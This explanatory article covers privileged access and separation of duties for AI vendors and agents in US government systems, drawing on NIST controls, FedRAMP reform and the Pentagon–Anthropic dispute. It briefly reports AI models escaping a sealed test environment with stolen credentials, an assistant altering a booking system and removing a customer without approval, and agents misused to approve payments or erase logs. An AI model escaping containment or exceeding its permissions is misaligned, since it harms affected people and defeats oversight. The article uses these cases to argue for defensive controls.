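# Access to government systems for AI vendors and their agents: privileged access and separation of duties

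## What privileged access and separation of duties mean in government systems

Privileged access is permission to do things on a computer system that ordinary users cannot, such as changing its settings, reading all of its data, creating accounts or shutting it down. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no person, company or program can complete it alone. Bookkeepers separated duties long before computers by keeping the clerk who handled cash away from the ledger, and government security rules later applied the same idea to software.

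Both ideas have become pressing again because governments now run AI models inside their own systems, and private companies make most of those models. Some of the models work as agents, with tools and permissions that let them act in other systems as well as answer questions. The company, its employees and its agents may all need some access to do what the government is paying for. Officials, vendors and security agencies disagree about how much, and the disagreement is harder to resolve because "access" covers several different things.

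### An invented benefits office

Suppose a federal benefits office pays a monthly housing allowance to 300,000 households. A caseworker prepares each payment by reading the application, checking the household's income and entering an amount. A supervisor approves it, and a payments officer releases the money to the bank. Some months later, an auditor from outside the office samples the payments and checks the records of who did what. A system administrator handles no claims but creates and removes everyone else's accounts.

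The office buys an AI agent from a vendor. At first the agent only compares applications with tax and rent records and drafts payments for the caseworker to check. The backlog shrinks. A manager points out that the supervisor approves nearly every claim under $500 anyway, so the office lets the agent approve those. A few months later, the office lets the agent release those payments too, because the payments officer has become the bottleneck. Each change is easy to defend, but together they let one program create, approve and send a payment, which the office would never have let a caseworker do.

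Real agencies face the same pressure. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes that view to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. An agency that has lost its supervisors can keep an approval step in its written procedures, but it still needs people to do the approving.

### What the federal rules require

US agencies take their definitions of privileged access and separation of duties from *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalog usually called SP 800-53. It is published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for the federal government. Each requirement in the catalog is a "control" with a short code.

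Separation of duties, control AC-5, requires an agency to identify and document which duties need separating, then set its system permissions to match. For example, an agency that bars caseworkers from approving their own claims must enforce that rule through their account permissions, not just a memo.

Separation of duties aims to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", in NIST's words. A dishonest caseworker in the benefits office can still invent a household, but the claim will be paid only if a supervisor is also dishonest or careless. Two people working together can still defeat the control. NIST also wants the people who administer access not to administer audit. An administrator with both powers could create a fake supervisor, approve a fake claim and delete the log entries. Agencies also have to check all their systems together, because a caseworker with a forgotten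 login to the bank-transfer system holds two duties, whatever the settings in the claims system.

The auditor's job depends on those logs. In May 2026 the White House budget office issued new logging rules, and according to PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracting, they cover systems that third parties run for agencies. Agencies must log changes of privilege, among other things, and keep the logs searchable for six months. So the auditor should be able to see when someone widened the agent's permissions, even if a contractor runs the machines. The budget office has also revised its guidance on agencies' internal controls, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, lists fraud and improper payments among the threats the revision addresses.

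Least privilege, control AC-6, is the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its current task needs. NIST applies it to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", so it covers an AI agent. The drafting agent needs to read the claim it is processing and save a draft. It doesn't need to open the other 299,999 files or change a family's bank details. AC-5 is less clear about AI agents. It concerns the duties of "individuals", and an agency could dispute whether two copies of one model count as two individuals.

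The duration of access matters as well as its scope. Standing access is permission that is always on, such as an administrator account that a vendor's support engineer keeps all year in case something breaks. Someone who steals the engineer's password could use it for up to a year. If the agency instead opens the account for two hours when something breaks, the stolen password works only during those two hours. Under one of NIST's enhancements (add-ons) to AC-6, agencies review privileges at set intervals and remove those that are no longer needed. That helps, though an unneeded account can remain open until the next review.

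Another enhancement prohibits privileged access by "non-organizational users". NIST counts contractors as organizational users where the agency treats them as equivalent to employees, a decision that depends on need to know, citizenship and the person's relationship to the organization. The prohibition therefore applies to a vendor's engineer only if the agency has not given them that status.

Another enhancement stops software from running with higher privileges than the person using it. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, which gives the version for cloud services, applies this to any software "except software explicitly documented". (FedRAMP is the US government program that assesses cloud services once so that many agencies can rely on the result.) Under that rule, an agent working for a caseworker could not release a payment, because the caseworker can't. But the rule lets the office document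 an exception for the agent, and a backlog would probably lead it to do so.

Agencies rate their systems by the harm a failure would do, and the rating determines which controls apply. The U.S. Department of Education's *Access Control Standards* (2025) require AC-5 (separation of duties) and AC-6 (least privilege) for moderate- and high-impact systems, and basic account management for all systems. A system that pays 300,000 families and holds their tax records would be hard to classify as low impact.

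### Four kinds of vendor access

When a vendor tells an agency that it has "no access", the agency should ask what the vendor cannot access. At the benefits office, the vendor might have one or more of the following kinds of access.

| Access to | What the vendor could do at the benefits office | What this does not include |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The servers | Restart, repair or stop the machines that run the model | A login to the payment system |
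| The model and its updates | Install a new version, or change the instructions and filters around it | A view of any family's claim |
| Prompts, data and logs | Read what caseworkers type, the files the agent opens and the record of its actions | The power to change the model or send a payment |
| The agent's credentials | Log in to the payment system as the agent and do whatever the agent may do | Any control over the model or the machines |

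The four come apart because different organizations can hold them. A cloud company may run the servers. The vendor supplies the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds those can run or alter it. The agency can store the prompts and logs itself, and it can issue the agent's credentials from the same system that issues its employees' logins. NIST also treats some of these parts separately. Its planned security guidance for AI, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists model weights, configuration settings and training data as distinct components to protect. (The odd title follows an executive order of September 2026, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence".)

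Credentials deserve the most attention, since an attacker who has them may need nothing else. They are usually secret keys or tokens that a program presents in place of a password. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a scenario similar to the benefits office example. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, then rewrites contracts and approves payments. These actions set off no alarm and look normal in the logs because they take place under a trusted identity. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which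 someone with few privileges gets a program with many to act for them.

The attacker in that scenario never accesses the model's weights or the vendor's servers, so an agency could lose the money even with an excellent vendor.

The table simplifies real systems in two places. A person with full control of a server can often read whatever passes through its memory, unless special hardware keeps the data encrypted during processing. Server access therefore often includes data access, and an agency that wants to separate the two has to pay for the engineering.

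The other leak is through model updates, and it is easier to miss. Suppose the vendor ships a new version that happens to be more lenient about missing rent receipts. The vendor has now changed which families get money without seeing a claim or holding a login, because the agent uses its own valid credentials to act on the new model's outputs. If asked whether it can get into the payment system, the vendor can truthfully say no. Restricting the vendor's logins would not prevent this, but least privilege limits the damage, since a caseworker may catch the errors if the agent can only write drafts.

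### Where the model runs

Who holds which kind of access depends a good deal on hosting, and three arrangements are usual.

In the first, the model runs in the vendor's own cloud. The office's software sends each prompt over an encrypted internet connection to servers that the vendor owns or rents, and the answer comes back the same way. Claims data leave the agency's system on every request, so more controls apply, and FedRAMP distinguishes between them. AC-20 covers access to and from outside systems, CA-3 covers the agreement between the two system owners when data cross the boundary, and SA-9 covers what the outside owner must do.

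Large cloud providers also run government regions, such as Amazon's GovCloud and Microsoft's Azure Government in the United States. These are separate groups of data centers for public-sector customers and their contractors. The cloud company typically runs the AI vendor's model there on its own machines, and the vendor's staff may have no login to them. The agency then has to consider both companies.

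Defense and intelligence agencies also use isolated classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet. The model and each update have to come in through a controlled transfer by people with security clearances. The vendor's practical power to alter the model or switch it off differs greatly between these arrangements, and the contract can change it further.

### Who signs for the risk

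Before any of this goes live, a US agency needs an authorization to operate, which is an official's signed decision to accept the risk of running the system. The procedure follows NIST's Risk Management Framework, set out in SP 800-37. The agency grades the system by potential harm, then selects controls from the catalog and puts them in place. Assessors test the controls, and the agency writes a plan for fixing any problems they find. The security and privacy plans, the assessment report and the repair plan then go to a senior "authorizing official", who signs or refuses. NIST requires that person to be a federal employee, so neither the vendor nor a contractor can sign. If the system processes personal data, as the benefits office's does, NIST also requires the agency's senior privacy official to review the documents. For a cloud service, the authorizing official can draw on an existing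 FedRAMP assessment. AI companies are now getting these assessments through a faster process called FedRAMP 20x, as Will (2026) reported of Perplexity in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

The signature means that a named person has accepted the remaining risk, which may still be large. Agencies can apply separation of duties to the signature too. NIST describes a joint authorization, in which an official from a second organization must also sign. At the benefits office, the obvious co-signer would be the tax agency, whose records the agent reads all day. A second signature takes time, however, and the authorization process already has a reputation for being slow. *Outpaced*, a 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, calls the process a major barrier to getting secure systems to the military quickly.

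An official who signs for an AI agent today also has less guidance than one who signs for ordinary software. As of October 2026, NIST was planning control sets for single agents and for groups of agents, but the only outline it had released for comment concerned predictive AI. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and how to tie an agent's actions back to the human who authorized them. Both questions are basic ones for a payment office. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counted more than 600 formal responses.

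Prediction is difficult even in trivial cases. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate commented on a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. In a system that manages a queue for housing payments, the same shortcut could leave a family without money for rent.

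For now, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Using an agent to release payments clearly goes against this advice. Using the office's original drafting agent probably does too, because it reads tax records.

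## Four views on how much access AI vendors should have

The US National Security Agency, one of the agencies behind that cautious advice, is part of the Defense Department. Four months earlier, the department's leaders had ordered that new AI models reach military staff within 30 days of public release. The disagreement over vendor access is therefore within the US government as well as between government and industry.

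Most of the debate is between four positions. Officials who run civilian technology programs want agencies to adopt AI broadly and quickly. Pentagon leaders want full control over how they use any model they buy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants to keep a few limits on how its customers use them. Security officials and investigative reporters want each vendor to have little access, subject to independent checks.

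### Broad and fast adoption

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the rest of the government, makes this case together with its FedRAMP program and the White House budget office. They believe that slow approval has left agencies with worse and less secure tools.

They have a good deal of evidence that authorization is slow. In a review of its 2025 fiscal year, FedRAMP (2025) described "a program operating in crisis". Final authorizations took more than a year and sometimes close to two, and only slightly more than 350 cloud services had completed the process in 13 years. A new vendor that found an agency to sponsor it could expect to spend two to three years on the process.

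FedRAMP's leaders also think the old rules made the products worse. The rules pushed companies to build separate government versions, which the leaders describe as less effective, lower in quality and more expensive than the commercial ones. FedRAMP quoted the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, as saying that a significant change to an existing product often took 4 to 12 months to approve. A federal agency might therefore still have an old login system months after a vendor gave its commercial customers a safer one.

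When GSA launched FedRAMP 20x in March 2025, it promised approval "in weeks instead of years" and argued that security would also improve. Under the new process, vendors supply automated evidence and keep it current, replacing the long written descriptions that reviewers used to read at intervals. In August 2025, GSA began prioritizing AI services, and its deputy administrator, Stephen Ehikian, said that automation helped reviewers understand a vendor's security choices more deeply and decide faster.

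Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, has attached a warning to the offer of speed. Nextgov's *Compliance theater is over* (2026) recounts a speech in which Waterman said that vendors unable to fix a known, exploitable flaw within days do not belong in the federal market. The new rules expect vendors to start reducing the risk from serious internet-facing flaws within two to four days, and to verify the state of their systems at least every three days. (The commentary is by Hemant Baidwan, the security chief of a company that sells security platforms, who has a commercial interest in the change.)

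Waterman's example was an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI models in a sealed test environment found a previously unknown flaw, got out and used stolen credentials to reach a live system before anyone caught them. A deadline for fixing known flaws wouldn't have covered this one, but a company that checks its systems every three days has a better chance of noticing intruders than one that checks every quarter.

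The same reforms give vendors more freedom over updates. FedRAMP is dropping the requirement that companies get approval before making a significant change to a product, as long as they keep their agency customers informed. At the benefits office, the vendor might then install a new version of the model and tell the office about it. The office would get improvements sooner but have less chance to test whether the new version treats missing rent receipts differently.

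The White House budget office has applied the same thinking to agencies' own rules. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, its director, Vought (2025), told agencies to remove unnecessary requirements and let officials at several levels accept risk, so that decisions don't all wait for the agency's head. When the White House (2025) announced the policy, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed bureaucracy and outdated procurement for "a widening gap" in AI adoption.

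The policy limits vendors' access. Vought requires agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI and to stop using it if they can't reduce those risks properly. He recommends contract terms that prevent lock-in, where an agency depends on a vendor because leaving would cost too much. Contracts should also bar vendors from using agency data to improve their commercial products without express permission.

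### Full government control

Vought's memo does not apply to AI inside national security systems. The military has its own policy, a six-page memo of January 9, 2026, in which the Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy. (The administration uses that name for the Defense Department, though only Congress can change it officially.)

The strategy requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Usage policies are the contractual rules in which a vendor states what its model may be used for. The strategy also gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the law and the department's own rules limit what the military does with a model, and the vendor adds no limits of its own.

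Most of the memo concerns speed. The newest models must be available within 30 days of public release, and the department will make a vendor's ability to meet that schedule a primary criterion for purchases. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any non-statutory requirement, and the memo lists authorizations to operate among the "blockers". It tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend).

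Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the democratic argument for "any lawful use" in February, after the department's negotiations with Anthropic had gone badly. The argument does not appear in the memo. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), Michael says that rules are normally made when Congress passes a law, the president signs it and agencies write the regulations. He argues that a company that adds policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" is exercising a power that nobody elected it to hold.

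Michael also makes practical arguments. One is that nobody can list the exceptions in advance. He told Pirate Wires that he had gone through a series of scenarios with Anthropic, and that the company wanted to judge for itself any case outside its terms. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he recalled answering. He also argues that an officer may not have time to consult a vendor about its terms of service. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’*, he gives the example of a hypersonic missile that the military has 90 seconds to shoot down.

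He also worried about a failure in the middle of an operation. Claude was the only AI model authorized for classified settings until early 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and Michael realized that an outage or a refusal by the model could leave troops at risk with no alternative. "Any lawful use" terms would stop a vendor from invoking its policy, but they would not fix an outage or, by themselves, remove a tendency to refuse that the model acquired in training. A second supplier would help with all three problems.

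Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’*. The Pentagon insisted on this principle even though its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in either of the uses Anthropic wanted to exclude. Michael does want safeguards on military AI, but "tuned for military applications" and with the government deciding what counts as misuse.

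Hegseth's demand is about the government's access to a company's product. The public text of the strategy has no rule on how much access a company's staff or software should have to military systems. That gap is surprising in a policy about control, because someone has to deliver and install those new models.

### Vendor-retained limits

On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive replied to the Pentagon's ultimatum in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He asked for two exceptions, with quite different arguments for each: mass domestic surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved.

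Amodei thinks fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defense, but that today's best models are not reliable enough to run them, and that Anthropic should not knowingly sell a product that endangers soldiers and civilians. His position is similar to that of an engine maker that refuses to certify its engine above a certain altitude. The customer has reason to listen because the maker has usually tested the product more than anyone else has. Amodei says he offered to work with the department to improve reliability, but it did not accept.

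This kind of argument should weaken as models improve, and outsiders can test it. If an independent laboratory found that a model could identify incoming missiles more reliably than a tired officer with 90 seconds to decide, Anthropic would have little argument left against that use. The maker's knowledge of its model is a strong reason to consult it, but less of a reason to let it decide alone.

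The worry behind the surveillance exception is that the model would do the job well, so it has little to do with reliability. As Amodei points out, the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but AI can assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life, and do so for millions of people. An "any lawful use" clause would allow this today, which in Amodei's view shows only that the law has not caught up with AI.

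Michael's democratic objection is strongest here. Anthropic's engineers may know better than Congress what the model makes possible, but that does not qualify them to decide what the country should permit. Amodei answers that declining to sell something is different from governing. He accepts that the department may choose another contractor, and he promised to help with the handover so that no operation suffered.

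That answer would be stronger in a market with several suppliers. While Claude was the only model on classified networks, a refusal by Anthropic worked much like a veto, at least until the department could install a replacement. Pentagon officials had threatened both to label the company a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei called these threats contradictory, writing that one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The department's reliance on a single model helps to explain the apparent contradiction, since a product can be both if the customer depends on it and the maker might withhold it.

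Anthropic's written demands had also been broader. Breaking Defense quoted a general usage policy that barred customers from designing weapons and from tracking any person's location without consent, including for "battlefield management applications". By the end of February, the company said it supported every lawful national security use except the two.

Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the military, defended Anthropic's two limits as "commonsense policies" in *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026). Emelia Probasco of CSET, the Georgetown research center, took a narrower position. She told DefenseScoop that she saw nothing wrong with a company asking how the military was using a new technology that "fails in unpredictable ways", but that insisting on its own rules would be different.

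The department applied the supply chain label to Anthropic, and OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work. Courts have since disagreed about the label. A California judge ruled against it in August (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but an appeals court ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon in September under a different rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

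### Minimal and divided access

No single document sets out the argument for keeping every vendor's access small, so it has to be pieced together from security guidance and reporting on earlier government technology projects. The argument applies even to honest vendors, because attackers can break into their systems and they occasionally hire a thief or ship a faulty update. In each case, the damage depends on how much access the vendor had.

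The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies apply this reasoning to agents. In one of their scenarios, an organization gives an agent permission to write anywhere on company devices so that it can install security patches. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, which removes some of the evidence without anyone having to break in.

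To prevent this, the agencies want organizations to divide the work among agents. One agent might read data, another coordinate the task and a third carry out the action, with firm limits on what passes between them. Several agents should have to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a human should also have to approve those with high stakes. No agent should be able to change its own permissions or write to the logs. The agencies also want regular outside reviews of who and what holds privileged access.

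At the benefits office, one agent could open a family's file, another could draft the payment, and only a payments officer could release it. An attacker who took over the drafting agent could draft a fraudulent payment but couldn't release it.

Investigative reporters have applied much the same logic to the companies. ProPublica's *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) draws three warnings from the government's move to cloud computing. The first two are that free offers from technology companies came with a price, and that the small federal office that vets cloud services was an early target of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. The third, and the most relevant to separation of duties, is that the government relies on private firms called third-party assessors to verify a vendor's security claims, and the vendor pays them. This is like letting a caseworker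 in a benefits office hire and pay the supervisor who approves the caseworker's claims.

The main weakness of this approach is that it needs people to review the permissions, read the logs and approve the high-stakes actions. FedRAMP traced part of its old bottleneck to a few overburdened agency security teams. Delay also hurts families, who keep waiting for their payments while an office reviews a tool that might have cleared the backlog.

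### Where the views can be combined

An agency can approve a product quickly and still give it narrow permissions. GSA wants to shorten the time before an agency can use a product, whereas least privilege limits what the product can do once it is in use. The cyber agencies recommend introducing agents in phases, with more access as they prove reliable and less if they fail. FedRAMP (2026) has proposed a step that would let agencies quickly pilot cloud services for low-risk applications based on existing outside assessments. Under a combined approach, the benefits office could have its drafting agent within weeks and take much longer to decide whether any agent should release money.

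Government control and divided access are also partly compatible. The Pentagon's strategy requires modular systems, with interfaces documented well enough that another company can connect its product without the original contractor's help. Defense One (2026) reported that people generally see this as favorable to startups. The requirement would also ease Michael's fear of depending on one supplier, since the department could replace a model without rebuilding everything around it.

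To install every new model within the 30-day limit, however, the department must either expand vendors' access by letting them into its systems regularly, or find enough skilled, cleared staff to test and install the updates itself. It may not have those staff. If it does neither and tests less, it will be responsible for deciding how to use a model without knowing much about how the model behaves.

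A vendor can also keep a limit in its contract without keeping any technical access. Anthropic could refuse in writing to supply autonomous weapons while having no login to the classified network and no way to switch the model off. That would remove much of the danger that Michael described, but the company would have to learn of a violation from someone else and then go to court. A vendor with a technical block could enforce its terms immediately, and the Pentagon does not want a supplier to have that power.

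Congress, unlike access controls, could settle what happens when a vendor refuses a lawful use that the government wants. Michael's argument relies on Congress's authority to make the rules, and Amodei's argument about surveillance depends on the claim that Congress has not yet made them. A statute on the bulk purchase of personal data would resolve much of their disagreement.

In October 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to write limits into the annual defense bill. A bipartisan Senate bill from the same month takes a lighter approach. It would direct the defense secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The government would learn more about its vendors through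 those measures, but they would not establish who sets the limits on use.

### Where they part

Most of the remaining disagreements are partly about facts that evidence could settle and partly about who should hold power or bear a burden.

1. Does a FedRAMP authorization show that a vendor is secure? GSA expects automated evidence to reveal more than paperwork did, while Dudley distrusts a system in which vendors pay their own assessors. The record of authorized products can help to settle this.
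2. Should foreign laws or ownership limit a vendor's access? Vought tells US agencies to buy American AI where they can, and European governments have the same worry about American companies. How often a foreign state would use its legal powers is a factual matter. How much a country should pay for protection against the possibility is not.
3. What can a vendor change or switch off after deployment? Michael feared a refusal in mid-operation, and Amodei promised that there would be no disruption. Engineers can establish what is possible in a given system, but whether a vendor ought to have an off switch is a question about power.
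4. How often do attackers reach governments through contractors, and would narrower access have stopped them? The case for dividing access depends heavily on the answer, and past break-ins supply a good deal of evidence.
5. Can a company keep its own employees from misusing access? People who want fast adoption have to rely on vendors' hiring and monitoring. The security agencies' approach assumes that those will sometimes fail.
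6. Can AI agents hold separate duties? Six national cyber agencies recommend dividing work among agents, but a division protects little if every agent makes the same mistake or obeys the same malicious instruction.
7. How should contracts divide duties among the agency, the company that operates the system and the company that develops the model? "Any lawful use" gives the agency the choice of uses. It does not determine who must test the model, report a failure or pay for the harm.
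8. How much should a government spend to avoid depending on one supplier? Michael, Vought and Dudley all worry about dependence, for different reasons. Keeping a second vendor ready costs money every year, including the years in which nothing goes wrong.

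## Whether FedRAMP authorization shows that a vendor is secure

GSA, which runs FedRAMP, does not promise that an approved service is secure. In a reply to ProPublica, it said the program's job is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk themselves. In a 2024 memo, the White House had asked more of FedRAMP, directing it to "analyze and validate the security claims" of cloud companies.

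A FedRAMP listing is closer to a collection of evidence about a vendor than a judgment that the vendor is secure, though an agency with no security specialists will probably read it as a judgment. The usefulness of the evidence depends on what the vendor included and how thoroughly anyone checked it.

### The older process

FedRAMP calls its older process Rev5, after the fifth revision of the NIST control catalog. Suppose the benefits office wants to be the first agency to use a vendor's cloud service. It begins by grading its system as low, moderate or high impact. The higher the grade, the more controls the vendor must meet. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* gives the totals in the 2023 lists as 156 for low, 323 for moderate and 410 for high, though FedRAMP has since revised them.

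The vendor describes in writing how it meets each control. A third-party assessor, hired and paid by the vendor, tests whether those descriptions are accurate and reports its findings. The office reviews the whole package, and if its authorizing official accepts the risk, it sends FedRAMP a signed authorization letter. FedRAMP staff review the package last and decide whether to approve it.

The vendor then reports on its security every month. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* describes the procedure for large changes. A vendor planning one first meets the agency's authorizing official and explains the likely effect on security. If they agree that the change is more than routine, the vendor files a formal request and engages an assessor.

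For a moderate-impact service, the vendor has to describe how it separates duties (AC-5) and limits privileges (AC-6). It would explain which engineers have administrator accounts, who approves those accounts and how often someone reviews the list. The assessor would read this description, interview a few administrators and inspect some accounts. These findings go out of date. If an engineer gets extra rights during an emergency in March, just after the assessor leaves, and still has them in November, the written description will still look fine.

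A low-impact service gets less scrutiny. Under the older process, FedRAMP's (2026) minimum list of controls for that level includes account management and remote access, but not separation of duties (AC-5) or least privilege (AC-6).

### Microsoft's GCC High

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. Its approval is the best-documented case of FedRAMP reviewers failing to get answers from a powerful vendor, though GCC High is not an AI product. ProPublica reconstructed the case from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

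The Justice Department authorized GCC High in early 2020, after an assessor and the department's own staff reviewed it. The package reached FedRAMP that April. Around the same time, the Government Accountability Office found that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor and that FedRAMP had approved many packages with missing details, so FedRAMP's reviewers began to examine packages more closely.

FedRAMP reviewers asked Microsoft for data flow diagrams, which show how information travels between servers and where the software encrypts and decrypts it. Without them, a reviewer can't tell whether an email sits unencrypted on some machine where an intruder or an administrator could read it. Microsoft said diagrams for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy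 that did not show where data was encrypted and decrypted. Members of the FedRAMP team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied that level of detail.

This went on for three years. In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review after 480 hours of staff time and 18 technical sessions, and told Microsoft it would have to start again if it still wanted approval. A reviewer told the Justice Department that whenever the team had been able to examine a previously opaque part of the product, it had found a problem.

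Microsoft and the Justice Department both objected. At a meeting that December, Melinda Rogers, who had made the original decision to authorize GCC High and was now the department's chief information officer, sat on Microsoft's side of the table and criticized FedRAMP's work, according to two people who were there. Without FedRAMP's approval, Rogers would have been the official responsible if hackers broke in. (Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" with the GCC High process.)

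Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team set the diagrams aside and asked for evidence. It managed to review only two of the product's many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how quickly it fixed them. The team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture."

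FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway, on December 26, 2024. The team wrote in its summary that a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H." Agencies could use the product during the review, and it had spread through the government and to defense contractors such as Boeing. FedRAMP attached conditions to the approval and warned in a cover report that the product carried unknown risks.

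The reviewers complained that they couldn't tell whether GCC High was secure, and by the time they said so, the government could no longer easily refuse to authorize it. None of this proves that GCC High was insecure.

### What the paid assessors contributed

Microsoft's assessors had more access to the company than FedRAMP did, so they should have found the gap first, and it seems they did. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms, Coalfire and then Kratos, said privately in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos still recommended the product in its official assessment.

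FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share criticism confidentially because it knew they might not want to put such criticism in a report for a paying client. This helped the reviewers, but an agency that read only the official assessment would have seen the recommendation and none of the doubts. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder, so it eventually put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can lead to a firm losing its accreditation.

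Kratos "absolutely refutes" the idea that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" and fixed problems where possible, and that FedRAMP never sent it the 2024 team's criticisms. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, conceded that there was "always something missing" from its drawings but blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for them. He also argued that FedRAMP should have taken its complaints to Kratos, since FedRAMP approves the assessors.

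Bergin's point about the standard is fair, although Amazon and Google apparently managed without one. Under his other argument, FedRAMP would have to accept the findings of an assessor whom the vendor chooses and pays, which would leave the government with very little say.

GSA did not answer questions about GCC High. It said that the payment arrangement "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet professional expectations, and that assessors should record any concerns as formal findings. A formal finding would be better than a private warning, but the assessor would still risk annoying its client.

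Prosecution is another check on false claims. The Justice Department has charged a former Accenture employee with misleading agencies about the security of the company's cloud platform. Prosecutors allege that she also hid the platform's deficiencies from Accenture's assessors and told others to conceal them during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty, and Accenture, which faces no charges, says it reported the matter itself. If the allegations are true, they show that even a diligent assessor can miss a lot when the vendor controls the demonstration.

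### How 20x changes the evidence

FedRAMP 20x replaces most of the written accounts with Key Security Indicators. Each is a short statement about security, for example that the vendor logs and monitors changes to its service. The vendor has to show that the statement is true and stays true. FedRAMP published the full set in June 2026 as part of its Consolidated Rules for 2026.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the rules took effect for new 20x vendors on July 4 and cut the deadline for reporting some security incidents to as little as 15 minutes. Every vendor must follow them from January 1, 2027. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gives June 11, 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications.

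A vendor can now apply to FedRAMP without an agency sponsor. FedRAMP calls its approval a "certification" to distinguish it from the authorization to operate that each agency still has to sign.

The rule for privileged accounts is much stricter under 20x. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) calls for a "least-privileged, role and attribute-based, and just-in-time" system of permissions, which the vendor keeps under review. "Just-in-time" means that access opens when someone needs it and closes afterward, so the rule is meant to limit standing access. It covers "all user and non-user accounts", which would include an AI agent that the vendor uses to maintain its service.

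Automated checks should also catch changes sooner. A vendor might run a program every hour that lists each account with administrator rights and flags any open for more than two hours. This check would have caught the engineer's leftover emergency rights on the same day in March.

The indicator is weaker on separation of duties. FedRAMP lists AC-5 among the related controls, but the indicator does not mention dividing tasks between people. A vendor could arguably comply while giving one engineer two hours' access to write, approve and install a change.

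The amount of evidence depends on the class of certification.

| Class | Older label | Evidence under 20x | Usually adequate for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Ready | A recent outside audit and seven indicators | Pilots and very low-risk uses |
| B | Low | One automated check per indicator, recommended but not required | Most low-impact systems |
| C | Moderate | At least two automated checks per indicator and six months of results | Most low- and moderate-impact systems |
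| D | High | At least four automated checks per indicator and 18 months of results | Most systems at any impact level |

A new vendor without six or 18 months of results can still get certified if it has the checks in place and agrees to collect the data.

FedRAMP warns that its class letters show "the level of assurance provided, not the level of security". A company with excellent security might choose Class B to avoid paying for the extra reporting. The benefits office could reasonably prefer a Class C vendor, but only because that vendor would give it more evidence to examine.

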